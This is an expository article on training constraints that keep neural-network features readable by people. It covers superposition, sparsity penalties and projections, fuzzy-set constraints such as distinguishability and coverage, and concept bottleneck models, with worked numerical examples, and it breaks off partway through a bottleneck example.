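# Training constraints that keep a neural network's internal features readable by people

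## What a readable feature is, and how training can be constrained

Training constraints for interpretability are rules added to a neural network's training so that people can tell what its internal parts stand for. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear rule. The best-known rule, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting number is the unit's activation for that input. A layer with 1,000 units therefore describes each input by 1,000 activations, which one can treat as a point in 1,000-dimensional space.

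Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, L, which engineers choose to measure how far the network's predictions fall from the right answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers don't specify what the inner units respond to, but some units still end up with an evident role. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to units in an image classifier that respond to curves. They add that units with such a clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

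### Features, and what makes one readable

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally: that the text is in French, say, or that a quotation mark is still open. A single unit may carry it, or a direction across many units may. For directions there is a simple formula. If property i is present with strength fᵢ and has the direction wᵢ, the layer's activations form the vector

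h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

We read property i back by taking the inner product of h and wᵢ, which means multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without committing to any. The first, any function of the input, is too broad. The second, a property that people understand, would exclude a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, even though a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on it. They lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit.

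The protein example shows why readability has to be a separate condition. A readable feature is one whose meaning a person can state briefly and then use to predict when the feature is active. The prediction matters as much as the statement, since a label that fits the ten strongest examples but fails on the next hundred explains little about the feature. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) similarly define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description that a person reads. Readability also depends on the reader. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) define it relative to a particular user, with that user's vocabulary and limited patience for long rules, and note that the field has no agreed formal conditions for it.

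### Why prediction alone does not favour readable features

If a layer's activations pass straight into another weighted sum, we can multiply the activations by any invertible matrix M, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, without changing the network's output on any input. The loss stays the same even though every unit in the layer now responds to something different, so the loss doesn't favor a readable version of the network over a scrambled one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which two features are stored on two units, one each, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. No information is lost, but each unit now responds to both features. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

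A ReLU breaks this equivalence because it acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' own axes special. This somewhat favors features that line up with units, but doesn't guarantee them, even when the network has plenty of units. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues survey, found that random starting weights can put several features on one unit, and that training can leave them there when other units are unused.

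Someone who discovers the right rotation can undo it. Superposition is harder to undo. It is the storing of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap because they must. Take three features, A, B and C, and a layer with only two units. Place their directions in the plane at 120 degrees to one another:

w_A = (1, 0), w_B = (−0.5, 0.87), w_C = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each pair has an inner product of −0.5, so reading one feature also subtracts half of each of the others. For example, the reading for A is A − 0.5B − 0.5C. The table shows the readings when each feature is either absent (0) or present (1).

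| Features present | Activations of the two units | Readings for A, B, C | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the ReLU removes the interference and recovery is exact. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, the activations are the same as for an empty input, and Shi and colleagues observe that no decoder could tell the two cases apart. The individual units are hard to interpret in every case, because the first outputs A − 0.5B − 0.5C, the second outputs 0.87(B − C), and neither quantity has a natural name.

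Training can arrive at such an arrangement because it often predicts better. Suppose each feature is independently present in 5% of inputs. A network that gives A and B a unit each and ignores C is wrong whenever C is present, so its average squared error is 0.05. The overlapping arrangement is wrong only when two or more features are present together, and its average error is about 0.004. The two errors are equal only when each feature is present in roughly 46% of inputs, and most properties of text and images are far rarer.

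Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These are toy networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. The incentive does carry over, because a network trained only on prediction can lower its loss by letting features overlap when useful features are rare and outnumber its units.

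### Penalty, projection and architecture

An engineer who wants readable features therefore has to put the demand into training explicitly. One way is a penalty. In place of L alone, training minimises

L + λΩ,

where Ω measures the unwanted structure and λ, a positive number, sets its price. For example, Ω can be the sum of the absolute values of a layer's activations, so that every active unit costs something.

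Penalties are easy to add to any network, but λ is hard to choose. It sets the trade-off between prediction and structure, and the engineer learns only after training how much structure a given value produces. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe a classifier that had to set half its weights to zero, for which finding a suitable λ took seven full training runs. Sometimes no value works. They give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a ceiling less than 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals the ceiling. Minimising cos x + λ sin x instead leads to one end of the interval, which either breaks the limit or reduces sin x to zero and leaves cos x larger than necessary. They prefer to specify the required level directly and let λ rise during training while the network violates it.

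Projection enforces the rule exactly by moving the weights, after each training step, to the nearest setting that obeys it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues do this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, which leaves about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models.

The remaining option is an architecture that satisfies the rule whatever its weights are. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) insert a bottleneck that passes only the few highest-scoring features, out of a large set, to the computation that follows. Projection and architecture both give hard constraints, which hold better than a penalty on unfamiliar inputs. In controlled experiments, Barbiero and colleagues found that properties imposed through the loss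 held only approximately and only on data like the training data, while the same properties built into the architecture held everywhere.

That guarantee covers only the formal rule, such as "at most this many active features" or "at most this many nonzero weights". No projection can ensure that a person can name the features that remain, because no formula exists for that. Every constraint of this kind therefore assumes that some measurable structure goes along with readability. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that added constraints can also complicate optimisation and raise the cost of training.

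### Constraining a network or reading a finished one

The usual alternative is to train the network only for prediction and interpret it afterwards. A researcher may fit a probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect a named property from the activations, or a sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of candidate directions without labels. Working afterwards has the considerable advantage of leaving the original network's performance unchanged, but it is hard to know whether the features these methods find are the ones the network uses.

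A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it, as Madsen and colleagues point out. Hänni and colleagues (2024), in a result that Shi and colleagues review, showed that a suitable untrained layer with random weights already makes "both X and Y" readable, to within a small error, for every pair of input properties. A probe for such a combination could therefore succeed on a network that had never learned it.

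Candidate directions have a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one component was kept at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. Changing a feature that the network really uses should change its output in the expected way, but on a test of such edits the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of these features, while still accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. A good score on the standard tests is therefore weak evidence that directions found in finished networks are real,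 though these results do not show that the directions are spurious.

A training constraint can guarantee that a network uses the features people inspect. If later computation receives only what has passed through a bottleneck, it can use only the features in that bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues call this property nativeness. They rightly list the accuracy of the human description as a separate requirement, since a network may depend entirely on a feature that nobody can describe. Constrained networks therefore still need inspection after training, with many of the same tools used on unconstrained ones.

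### The frontier between performance and readability

Performance is how well the network does its task, as measured by its loss on new data or its accuracy on benchmarks. Readability is how well people can state what the network's features mean and predict when they are active. Readability is harder to measure because it requires human readers, so researchers often use a proxy. Gao and colleagues, for example, count the connections in the smallest part of the network that can still perform a simple task.

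One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both quantities and better on one. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies this test to explanations of opaque models, but it works equally well for the models themselves. The networks that no other dominates form the frontier, where improving one quantity means losing some of the other. Tightening a constraint can move a network along the frontier, while a better method moves the frontier itself. Gao and colleagues saw both effects. When they removed more weights from a network of fixed size, the task-specific parts became smaller and prediction got worse. When they enlarged the network but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the parts became smaller and prediction improved. Researchers disagree about whether the two quantities have to trade off, and Barbiero and colleagues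 argue that they don't.

The question is whether training constraints can keep a network's features readable without a large loss of performance. "Large" has no agreed threshold. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) finds no formal study of how much statistical performance is lost to interpretability, and cites a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which the best transparent model trailed the best opaque one by less than 5% in accuracy on average. That gap might be trivial in a film recommender but unacceptable in a screening test. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) computes a range of frontier models and leaves the choice to the needs of the application. For large networks, the loss is also reported in different units, so we can't tell from the following two figures which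 loss is larger. Madsen and colleagues report benchmark scores within about 10% of comparable models that had more training compute, whereas Mack and colleagues report matching an ordinary model at 8 to 14 times its training compute.

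## Distinguishability and coverage in fuzzy models

Engineers in fuzzy modelling, a branch of machine learning, ran into the readability problem in the 1990s, on models small enough to draw on a page. A fuzzy model computes with rules in ordinary words, such as "if the room is cold, turn the heater up". Each word stands for a numerical function, and engineers wanted to tune those functions on data so that the words still described them. They expressed this requirement as inequalities that a training algorithm can enforce, and studied the trade-off between readability and accuracy.

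### Fuzzy sets, rules and neuro-fuzzy networks

An ordinary set has a sharp edge: if "warm" begins at 18 °C, a room at 17.9 °C is not warm at all. A fuzzy set has a slope instead. Its membership function, μ, gives every value a number from 0 to 1 for how far that value belongs to the set. A triangular function rises in a straight line from 0 at a point a to 1 at b, then falls back to 0 at c. A Gaussian function is a smooth bell with centre m and width σ:

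μ(x) = exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ²).

If the fuzzy set "cold" is centred at 10 °C and "warm" at 20 °C, each with a width of 5 °C, a room at 17 °C belongs to "cold" to degree 0.38 and to "warm" to degree 0.84. The fuzzy sets for one variable together form its partition.

A rule joins a condition to a conclusion. If the condition mentions several variables, as in "if the temperature is low and the humidity is high", the model multiplies the memberships or takes the smallest of them. The result is the rule's firing strength, w, which sets how much the rule counts for this input. In rules of the Mamdani type, named after the engineer who first built a fuzzy controller, the conclusion is another fuzzy set. In the simplest Takagi-Sugeno rules it is a number, v, and the model outputs the average of these numbers, weighted by firing strength:

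ŷ = (w₁v₁ + … + w_R v_R) / (w₁ + … + w_R).

With two rules, "if cold, set the heater to 10" and "if warm, set it to 0", the heater in a room at 17 °C is set to 10 × 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.84), or about 3.1.

A neuro-fuzzy network carries out the same calculation in layers. Units in the first layer compute memberships, units in the next compute firing strengths, and the last layer takes the average. Unlike units in an ordinary network, each first-layer unit has a name when training starts. If the sets are Gaussian and the rules multiply memberships, every step is smooth. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing how the loss changes with each adjustable number in a network, can then be used to tune the centres, widths and conclusions.

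According to Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, researchers until about 1990 wrote their fuzzy models mostly from expert knowledge, with a few simple variables, and assumed that such models were inherently readable. In the 1990s they turned to learning rules from data, which made the models more accurate but their rules extremely complicated. Some researchers began to object that a fuzzy model is readable only if somebody designs it to be.

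### How backpropagation makes two words mean the same thing

Suppose the two-rule network meets one odd training example, a room at 25 °C where somebody had left the heater on 5. The network outputs only 0.18. For the squared error L = ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the right answer, the derivative with respect to the centre of rule r's set is

∂L/∂m_r = (ŷ − y) · (v_r − ŷ) · (w_r / Σw) · (x − m_r) / σ².

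The four factors are the network's error, the gap between the rule's conclusion and the current output, the rule's share of the total firing strength, and the scaled distance from the set's centre to the example. None depends on the word attached to the set or penalises closeness to a neighbouring set.

The derivative is −0.51 for "cold" and +0.17 for "warm". Gradient descent moves each centre against its derivative, so a step of size 1 moves "cold" from 10 to 10.51 and "warm" from 20 to 19.83. Moving "cold" towards 25 °C and "warm" away from it raises the network's output there, as the example requires. If only the centres can move and the steps are small, the two sets keep approaching each other. The error reaches zero when 25 °C belongs equally to both. For two sets of equal width with centres below 25, that happens only when the centres coincide, so training fits the example perfectly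 but makes "cold" and "warm" the same set.

Real data contain many examples that move the fuzzy sets in different directions, and training also changes the sets' widths and the rules' conclusions. The sets sometimes stay apart, but only because the data happen to keep them apart. *Towards neuro-linguistic modeling* (1999) concludes that unconstrained backpropagation cannot guarantee membership functions that represent words people can interpret. Similarly, the rotated network in the previous section had the same loss whether or not its units had a clear meaning.

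### Five properties, and the formulas for them

*Semantic constraints for membership function optimization* (de Oliveira, 1999) proposed properties that membership functions should have and expressed them as nonlinear constraints for an optimiser such as backpropagation. Galende, Gacto and colleagues attribute distinguishability, normality, natural zero positioning and coverage to that paper. *Integration of an Index to Preserve the Semantic Interpretability in the Multiobjective…* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2010) lists a moderate number of sets among the same classic criteria. Each property has a simple form, in which M is the number of sets for a variable and θ and ε are thresholds the engineer chooses.

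| Property | What it requires | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate number of sets | People can remember all the labels | M ≤ 9, and usually 3 to 5 |
| Normality | At least one value belongs to the set fully | max μᵢ(x) = 1 over all x |
| Natural zero positioning | Zero, if it is in the range, belongs fully to some set | μᵢ(0) = 1 for some i |
| Distinguishability | Two sets overlap only to a limited height | max over x of min(μᵢ(x), μⱼ(x)) ≤ θ |
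| Coverage | Every value belongs well enough to some set | max over i of μᵢ(x) ≥ ε, for every x |

The limit on the number of sets comes from psychological studies, cited by Alonso and colleagues, which suggest that short-term memory holds at most nine items. Mencar (2009), in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Information Granules*, notes that more recent experiments found a lower capacity and that the exact figure remains unsettled. A set whose highest membership is 0.6 fails normality because no value fully fits its label. Natural zero positioning comes from control engineering, where an operator needs a set meaning "nearly zero". Mencar extends it to any value that matters in an application, such as the freezing point of water or 37 °C for a patient's temperature.

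Mencar also explains why the coverage threshold is usually 0.5. If a temperature scale has sets for "cold" and "hot" but nothing between them, a middling temperature belongs to both only slightly, so the best available description is "not cold and not hot". People have a positive word for it, "warm", and adding a set with that name restores coverage.

Engineers measure distinguishability by possibility or similarity. Possibility, the height in the table, is the highest membership that two sets share at any single value. Similarity is usually the area under both curves divided by the area under at least one of them, also known as intersection over union. Mencar observes that possibility often takes less computation, since it usually follows directly from the parameters of the two functions.

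Distinguishability and coverage pull against each other. Narrow spikes satisfy distinguishability perfectly but leave most of the range without a description, whereas very broad sets cover everything and differ in nothing. An engineer therefore has to impose both. Pota and Esposito, in *Insights into Interpretability of Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, give a pair of penalties for the purpose. Both use a generalised sum of the memberships at x:

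S_p(x) = (μ₁(x)^p + … + μ_M(x)^p)^(1/p).

The distinguishability penalty sums (S_p(x) − 1)² over all x where S_p(x) exceeds 1. The coverage penalty sums (ε − S_p(x))² over all x where S_p(x) falls below ε. Both penalties are smooth enough for gradient descent.

A larger p makes the coverage requirement stricter and the distinguishability requirement looser. With p = 1 the formula is a plain sum, so two sets with memberships of 0.25 each satisfy a coverage threshold of 0.5, although neither describes the value well. As p grows, S_p falls toward the largest single membership, which is 0.25 in this example. Where two sets cross at height 0.61, S₁ is 1.22 and incurs a distinguishability penalty, but S₂ is 0.86 and incurs none.

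### Order, complementarity and what the formulas leave out

Each pair of sets can pass these tests and the sets can still violate the expected order. Gaussian sets of unequal width violate the expectation that, as the temperature rises, "cold" fits less well and "warm" takes over. If "cold" has a centre of 10 °C and a width of 10 °C, and "warm" has a centre of 20 °C and a width of 3 °C, their curves cross at 17.7 °C, between the two centres as they should, and again at 24.3 °C. A room at 27 °C therefore belongs more to "cold" (to degree 0.24) than to "warm" (0.07). Pota and Esposito regard this as a serious defect of Gaussian sets, and object to the weaker definition of order that other researchers adopted to keep using them.

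Later lists add complementarity, which requires the memberships at every value to sum to 1. Galende and colleagues include it in their classification of readability criteria. Mencar would discard it, arguing that it has a technical rationale but no justification in terms of interpretability. Pota and Esposito consider it very useful, because a partition that satisfies it incurs neither of their penalties when p = 1. Mencar is right that readers don't need the rule, since a person can make sense of "cold to degree 0.4 and warm to degree 0.8" although the numbers sum to more than 1. Engineers may still want it as a shortcut. If memberships sum to 1 and no more than two sets overlap at any value, neighbouring sets cross at a membership of exactly 0.5, which satisfies the usual coverage threshold and keeps overlap low.

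Gaussian sets can never satisfy complementarity. At the centre of "warm", its own membership is already 1, and the tails of its neighbours push the sum above 1. Triangular sets at equal distances, each ending where its neighbour peaks, satisfy it exactly, but their corners are awkward for gradient descent. Pota and Esposito recommend sets built from sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped steps from 0 to 1. If s is such a step, "cold" can be defined as 1 − s(x − 15), "warm" as s(x − 15) − s(x − 25), and "hot" as s(x − 25). The three sum to 1 for every x, wherever training moves the two boundaries, so the architecture enforces complementarity as a hard constraint. The sets lose a little normality, since "warm" peaks at 0.987 instead of 1 with the standard sigmoid.

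Flat-topped sets have another advantage when the correct output is constant over a stretch of the input. One flat-topped set can describe the whole stretch, while triangular sets need a peak at each end. In one of Pota and Esposito's examples, a curve that takes six triangular sets takes only three trapezoidal ones, so a person has fewer labels to learn. Both versions have four adjustable numbers.

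There is still no settled answer to how many of these rules a model should obey. *Interpretability constraints for fuzzy information granulation* (Mencar and Fanelli, 2008) surveyed the proposals and found no agreement on which to adopt. *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables* (Bodenhofer and Bauer, 2005) describes the earlier ones as mostly heuristic assumptions about shape and overlap. Even a partition that obeys every rule can be wrong for its reader. Alonso and colleagues consider cointension central to readability, meaning that the fuzzy set and the reader's concept should pick out roughly the same things. No formula in the table tests for that. For example, three evenly spaced sets between 10 and 30 °C satisfy all the relevant formulas but would mislead someone who considers 20 °C hot.

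### How much freedom is left

Three Gaussian sets, "cold", "warm" and "hot", centred at 10, 20 and 30 on a range from 10 to 30, show how tightly the two main constraints bind. Let d be the spacing between centres, here 10, and let all three sets have the same width σ. Neighbours cross halfway between their centres, at a distance of d/2 from each, so the height of the crossing is

exp(−(d/2)² / 2σ²) = exp(−d² / 8σ²).

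Two neighbouring Gaussian fuzzy sets of equal width σ, with centres a distance d apart, cross at a height of exp(−d²/8σ²). Coverage between the centres is lowest at this crossing, so keeping it at 0.5 or above requires d/σ ≤ √(8 ln 2), or about 2.35. Limiting the height of the overlap to 0.7 requires d/σ ≥ √(8 ln(1/0.7)), or about 1.69. If the centres are 10 apart, σ must be between about 4.25 and 5.92 to meet both limits.

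| Width σ | Height where neighbours cross | Intersection over union | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Coverage fails |
| 4.25 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Narrowest width allowed |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.19 | Both constraints hold |
| 5.92 | 0.70 | 0.25 | Widest width allowed |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.36 | Distinguishability fails |

A value that belongs fully to one set can still belong partly to the next. At the centre of "warm", membership in "cold" equals the fourth power of the height at which the two sets cross, so it ranges from 0.06 to 0.24 across the permitted band. A fully warm room can therefore also count as about a quarter cold, which most people would accept.

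The widest permitted sets are about 1.4 times as wide as the narrowest, whatever the spacing. Before the constraints, this partition had six adjustable numbers, three centres and three widths. If the centres stay fixed and the sets share a width, only that width can vary, and only within this 40% range. Shifting the centres and letting the widths differ gives training some more freedom, but the sets must still satisfy both constraints. Mencar therefore describes interpretable models as highly biased, in the statistical sense that they can fit only a limited range of shapes, and warns that accuracy may suffer.

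### Merging, stepping and repairing

Mencar describes methods that use data to refine an initial partition without violating the constraints. Some merge and split sets, some adjust the sets' parameters, and some do both. For example, a neuro-fuzzy network may start with sets and rules derived from the data, often with several nearly identical sets for the same variable. A procedure that does both could first merge any two sets whose intersection over union exceeds a threshold, say 0.65. It would then repeatedly take an ordinary gradient step and repair the sets' overlap and spacing by moving any parameters that had crossed their limits back within them. It would also merge again at intervals, since sets that began apart may become near-duplicates during training.

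The repair is a form of projection, so the network satisfies the limits at the end of each round, not merely on average. Merging sets reduces the number of labels, and two rules that differ only in the merged sets can also be combined.

How much accuracy a model loses to these limits probably depends on the data. If the system responds smoothly and its measurements contain noise, a few broad sets may capture most of the predictable variation. If the data follow an exact law, a model can keep improving as long as it can refine its curves, but this refinement needs sets with irregular widths and positions, which the constraints are meant to prevent.

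Merging without repair would not keep the sets readable, as the Gaussian example shows. With a threshold of 0.65, two sets of equal width merge only when their centres are within about 0.54σ of each other, where they cross at a height of 0.96. Pairs that cross at heights between 0.7 and 0.96 overlap too much for a person to tell apart, but they are not merged. A lower threshold would merge more pairs, but it would have to fall to 0.25 to match a ceiling of 0.7 on the crossing height, and the procedure would then merge sets that a small shift could have separated.

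### Searching for a whole frontier

A single constrained run gives one compromise between accuracy and readability. Gacto and colleagues searched for many at once with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate models, combines and mutates them, and retains those that no other candidate beats on every goal. The retained models approximate the frontier described in the previous section.

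They had three goals: low squared error, few rules, and sets that stay close to their original meaning. For the last goal they devised an index called GM3M. Let a triangular set have the corners a, b and c before tuning and a′, b′ and c′ afterwards. The index combines three comparisons:

- δ = 1 − |b − b′| / I, where I is the furthest that the centre may move;
- γ, the smaller of the ratios (b − a)/(c − b) and (b′ − a′)/(c′ − b′), divided by the larger;
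- ρ, the smaller of the old and new areas, divided by the larger.

For each comparison the index takes the value of the worst set in the model, so that many good sets can't hide a ruined one. Then

GM3M = (δ · γ · ρ)^(1/3),

which is 1 when nothing has changed and 0 when any of the three has failed completely.

Suppose "warm" has corners at 10, 20 and 30 °C, and tuning moves them to 12, 22 and 30 °C. During the search, each corner can move at most halfway towards the next, so I is 5 and δ is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The left side of the triangle was as long as the right and is now 1.25 times as long, so γ is 0.8. The area has shrunk from 10 to 9, so ρ is 0.9. If no other set has a lower δ, γ or ρ, the index is the cube root of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.76. The halfway limit also prevents the sets from changing places. The centres of "warm" and "hot" can at most meet, at 25 °C, where δ and the index are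 both 0.

Gacto and colleagues ran the search 30 times on each of nine real regression problems. An existing algorithm generated the initial rules using evenly spaced triangular fuzzy sets. Each candidate model specified whether to keep each initial rule and gave the three numbers that define each triangle. For comparison, they also ran a search that could change the same rules and sets but optimized only accuracy.

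The most accurate solutions from the search with three goals were also its least readable, yet they had lower test error, fewer rules and a higher index than the models from the accuracy-only search. In one run, which tuned the sets and kept all the rules, the most readable solution had about 37% less test error than the initial model, and its index stayed near 1.

These results are less surprising than they look. The 37% improvement is relative to a crude starting point, whose sets were defined without the data, and does not show how the model compares with an opaque one. The search with extra goals could beat the accuracy-only search because such goals can make the most accurate candidate easier to find, though they cannot raise the best accuracy available. Gacto and colleagues suggest that having several goals keeps the population diverse, which helps the search explore a complicated space.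 They report that the advantage disappeared when the search only selected rules, a much simpler task.

As they acknowledge, the index measures only how close the final sets stay to the starting sets. If an expert supplied the starting sets, a high value means that the expert's words still apply, but it doesn't make arbitrary starting sets any more meaningful. Galende and colleagues defend relative measures of this kind because readability depends on the problem and on the person, and they extended the index to sets of other shapes. Alonso and colleagues reviewed the field's many indexes and found that most only count rules, conditions or sets, and that none was generally accepted.

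### Can readable sets improve accuracy?

Most of this literature treats the trade-off between accuracy and readability as a fact, and Alonso and colleagues call the two goals conflicting by nature. José Valente de Oliveira, who proposed the 1999 constraints, came to doubt this in his work with Paulo Fazendeiro. In *A Working Hypothesis on the Semantics/Accuracy Synergy*, they point out that no theoretical result proves that fuzzy modelling must involve a trade-off or rules one out, and they set out to study the question empirically.

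Fazendeiro and Valente de Oliveira worked on a controller that gives muscle relaxants to patients during surgery. It has to be accurate, and it has to be readable because anaesthetists are reluctant to hand over the task to a system whose actions they can't check. An anaesthetist supplies the words and the rules, and an evolutionary algorithm tunes the fuzzy sets. They compared several versions of the algorithm and found that each did better when the initial population included one model with meaningful sets. In a related paper, *Semantic issues in the tuning of fuzzy systems with genetic algorithms*, they present constraints meant to preserve meaning in the same controller without sacrificing performance.

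Constraints cannot lower the best achievable training loss, because the models that satisfy them are a subset of all the models. Readable sets can therefore help only if the algorithm would otherwise miss the best model, or if the best model on the training data is not the best on new data. The anaesthesia result is an example of the first case. A model with meaningful sets was a good starting point for the search, much as an expert's guess would be, but the result does not show whether the final controllers still had meaningful sets.

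The constraints could plausibly also help on new data, especially where examples are few and an unconstrained network would fit its sets to noise, as the two-rule network did for the heater at 25 °C. Mencar cites work that treats gaps in coverage as a symptom of overfitting. Castiello, Fanelli and colleagues report good classification accuracy from very compact rule bases whose partitions satisfied readability constraints from the outset. But where the data contain precise, repeatable detail, broad sets can't fit it, and the constraints can raise the error on new data as well. Whether readable sets help or hurt therefore depends on how much of this detail the data contain and how well the optimiser works without the constraints.

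### Many inputs, many rules

All the results so far concern models with few inputs, and fuzzy models become unwieldy as inputs are added. With three sets for each variable and one rule for each combination, two inputs need nine rules, nine inputs need 19,683, and twenty need about 3.5 billion. To keep the number of rules reasonable, Gacto and colleagues started with five sets per variable on smaller problems and three on problems with nine or more variables.

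Fuzzy sets can cover every variable while the rules still leave some inputs poorly covered. Alonso and colleagues state that, for every input, at least one rule is usually required to fire with a strength of about 0.5. Suppose each rule multiplies its membership values and neighbouring sets cross at height h. For an input halfway between two centres on each of n variables, the strongest rule then fires at hⁿ. With two variables, h² ≥ 0.5 requires a crossing height of at least 0.707, which is above the ceiling of 0.7 in the Gaussian example, so no width there satisfies both the coverage and distinguishability requirements. With ten variables, the sets would have to cross at 0.93, where no one could tell them apart.

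Using the smallest membership instead of the product removes this conflict, because the strongest rule then fires at h regardless of the number of inputs. But it reduces neither the number of rules nor the number that fire together. Where two sets overlap on every variable, an input activates up to 2ⁿ rules, or 1,024 for ten inputs, and a person who wants to know why the model gave its answer would have to read them all. For this reason, Alonso and colleagues list a small average number of firing rules as a separate criterion.

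The product causes a subtler problem in large models that keep only some of the rules. In these models, a rule's firing strength is exp(−E), where E is the sum of the scaled squared distances on all the variables. Suppose E averages 0.50 per variable for one rule and 0.55 for another. With four inputs, the first rule is 1.2 times as strong, and the output blends the two. With 200 inputs, it is about 22,000 times as strong, so the output depends almost entirely on the first rule, even though each set still looks like a gentle slope when plotted alone. Wider sets would restore the blending but would be harder to distinguish.

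Engineers usually avoid the explosion in the number of rules by covering less of the input space. Mencar describes the common assumption that inputs will resemble the training data, so the model needs rules only where there are examples. When an unfamiliar input arrives, every rule fires weakly and the output means little. One remedy is a default rule that fires where no other does and can trigger a special action, such as a warning.

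Methods for finding the populated regions can produce fuzzy sets that are hard to tell apart. A clustering algorithm can supply one rule per cluster, but each cluster is projected onto every variable as a separate set, so twenty clusters may leave twenty overlapping sets on the temperature scale. Merging similar sets reduces the number, but Mencar notes that the result often violates coverage or another constraint. A tree that splits the data on one variable at a time keeps rules short, since each rule mentions only the variables on its path. However, different branches may split the same variable at slightly different points, which leaves several versions of "warm". A more promising approach clusters the data first and then clusters the results on each variable separately, so that all the rules share a few well-separated sets.

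The rules also have to be few and short. Mencar applies the limit of short-term memory to the number of sets for each variable, conditions in each rule and rules in the model. Taken literally, this allows about seven of each. Selecting variables, either for the whole model or for each rule, can make a problem with dozens of inputs fit within this limit if most of the inputs don't matter. This doesn't work for an image, because thousands of pixels each matter a little and no single pixel means anything.

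Stacking layers of rules would keep each layer small, but it would undermine the method's reliance on inputs that people already understand. "Cold" and "warm" are readable because people know temperature as a quantity with an order and a scale. The second layer of a deep network receives numbers computed by the first, and readers cannot interpret even a well-spaced partition of such a number into "low", "medium" and "high" until somebody can say what the number measures.

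## Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck gives names to numbers inside the network, whereas fuzzy models start from inputs that already have names. An engineer lists concepts, such as "has black wings", collects labels marking which training images show each one, and trains a layer with one unit per concept to match those labels. The network has to compute its answer from that layer.

Researchers were using such models by 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* how to turn almost any network into one, and most later work builds on their version.

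### Three ways to train the bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept predictor, g, turns an image x into k activations, one for each concept. The label predictor, f, turns those activations into a label, so the output is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an ordinary network to k units and add a concept loss, L_C, which measures how far the activations are from the concept labels c. The task loss, L_Y, measures how far the output is from the correct label y. The network needs concept labels only during training.

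This combines a hard constraint with a penalty. The architecture guarantees that f receives k numbers and nothing else, while the concept loss merely encourages those numbers to match their names. There are three ways to fit the two parts, with each loss summed over the training examples:

- Independent training chooses g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential training chooses g in the same way, freezes it, and then chooses f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
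- Joint training chooses both at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c).

In independent training, f is trained only on the true concept values, so it can't learn to use anything else that g's activations contain. However, it gets no training on the imperfect activations it will receive in use. Sequential training removes that mismatch, but f can then learn to use any accidental pattern in the activations. In joint training, the task loss also changes g, so gradient descent can add extra information about the label to the activations whenever this lowers L_Y by more than it raises λL_C. As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training.

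### Correcting a concept

Suppose a small bottleneck has three concepts, black wings (w), black beak (b) and large size (s), and a label predictor that adds them up with these weights:

- crow = 2w + 2b − 2s
- raven = 2w + 2b + 2s − 2
- gull = 2 − 2w − 2b + 2s

A photograph of a raven gives activations of 0.9 for black wings, 0.9 for black beak and 0.2 for large size. The scores are 3.2 for crow, 2.0 for raven and −1.2 for gull. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities of 76%, 23% and 1%, so the network misclassifies the raven as a crow.

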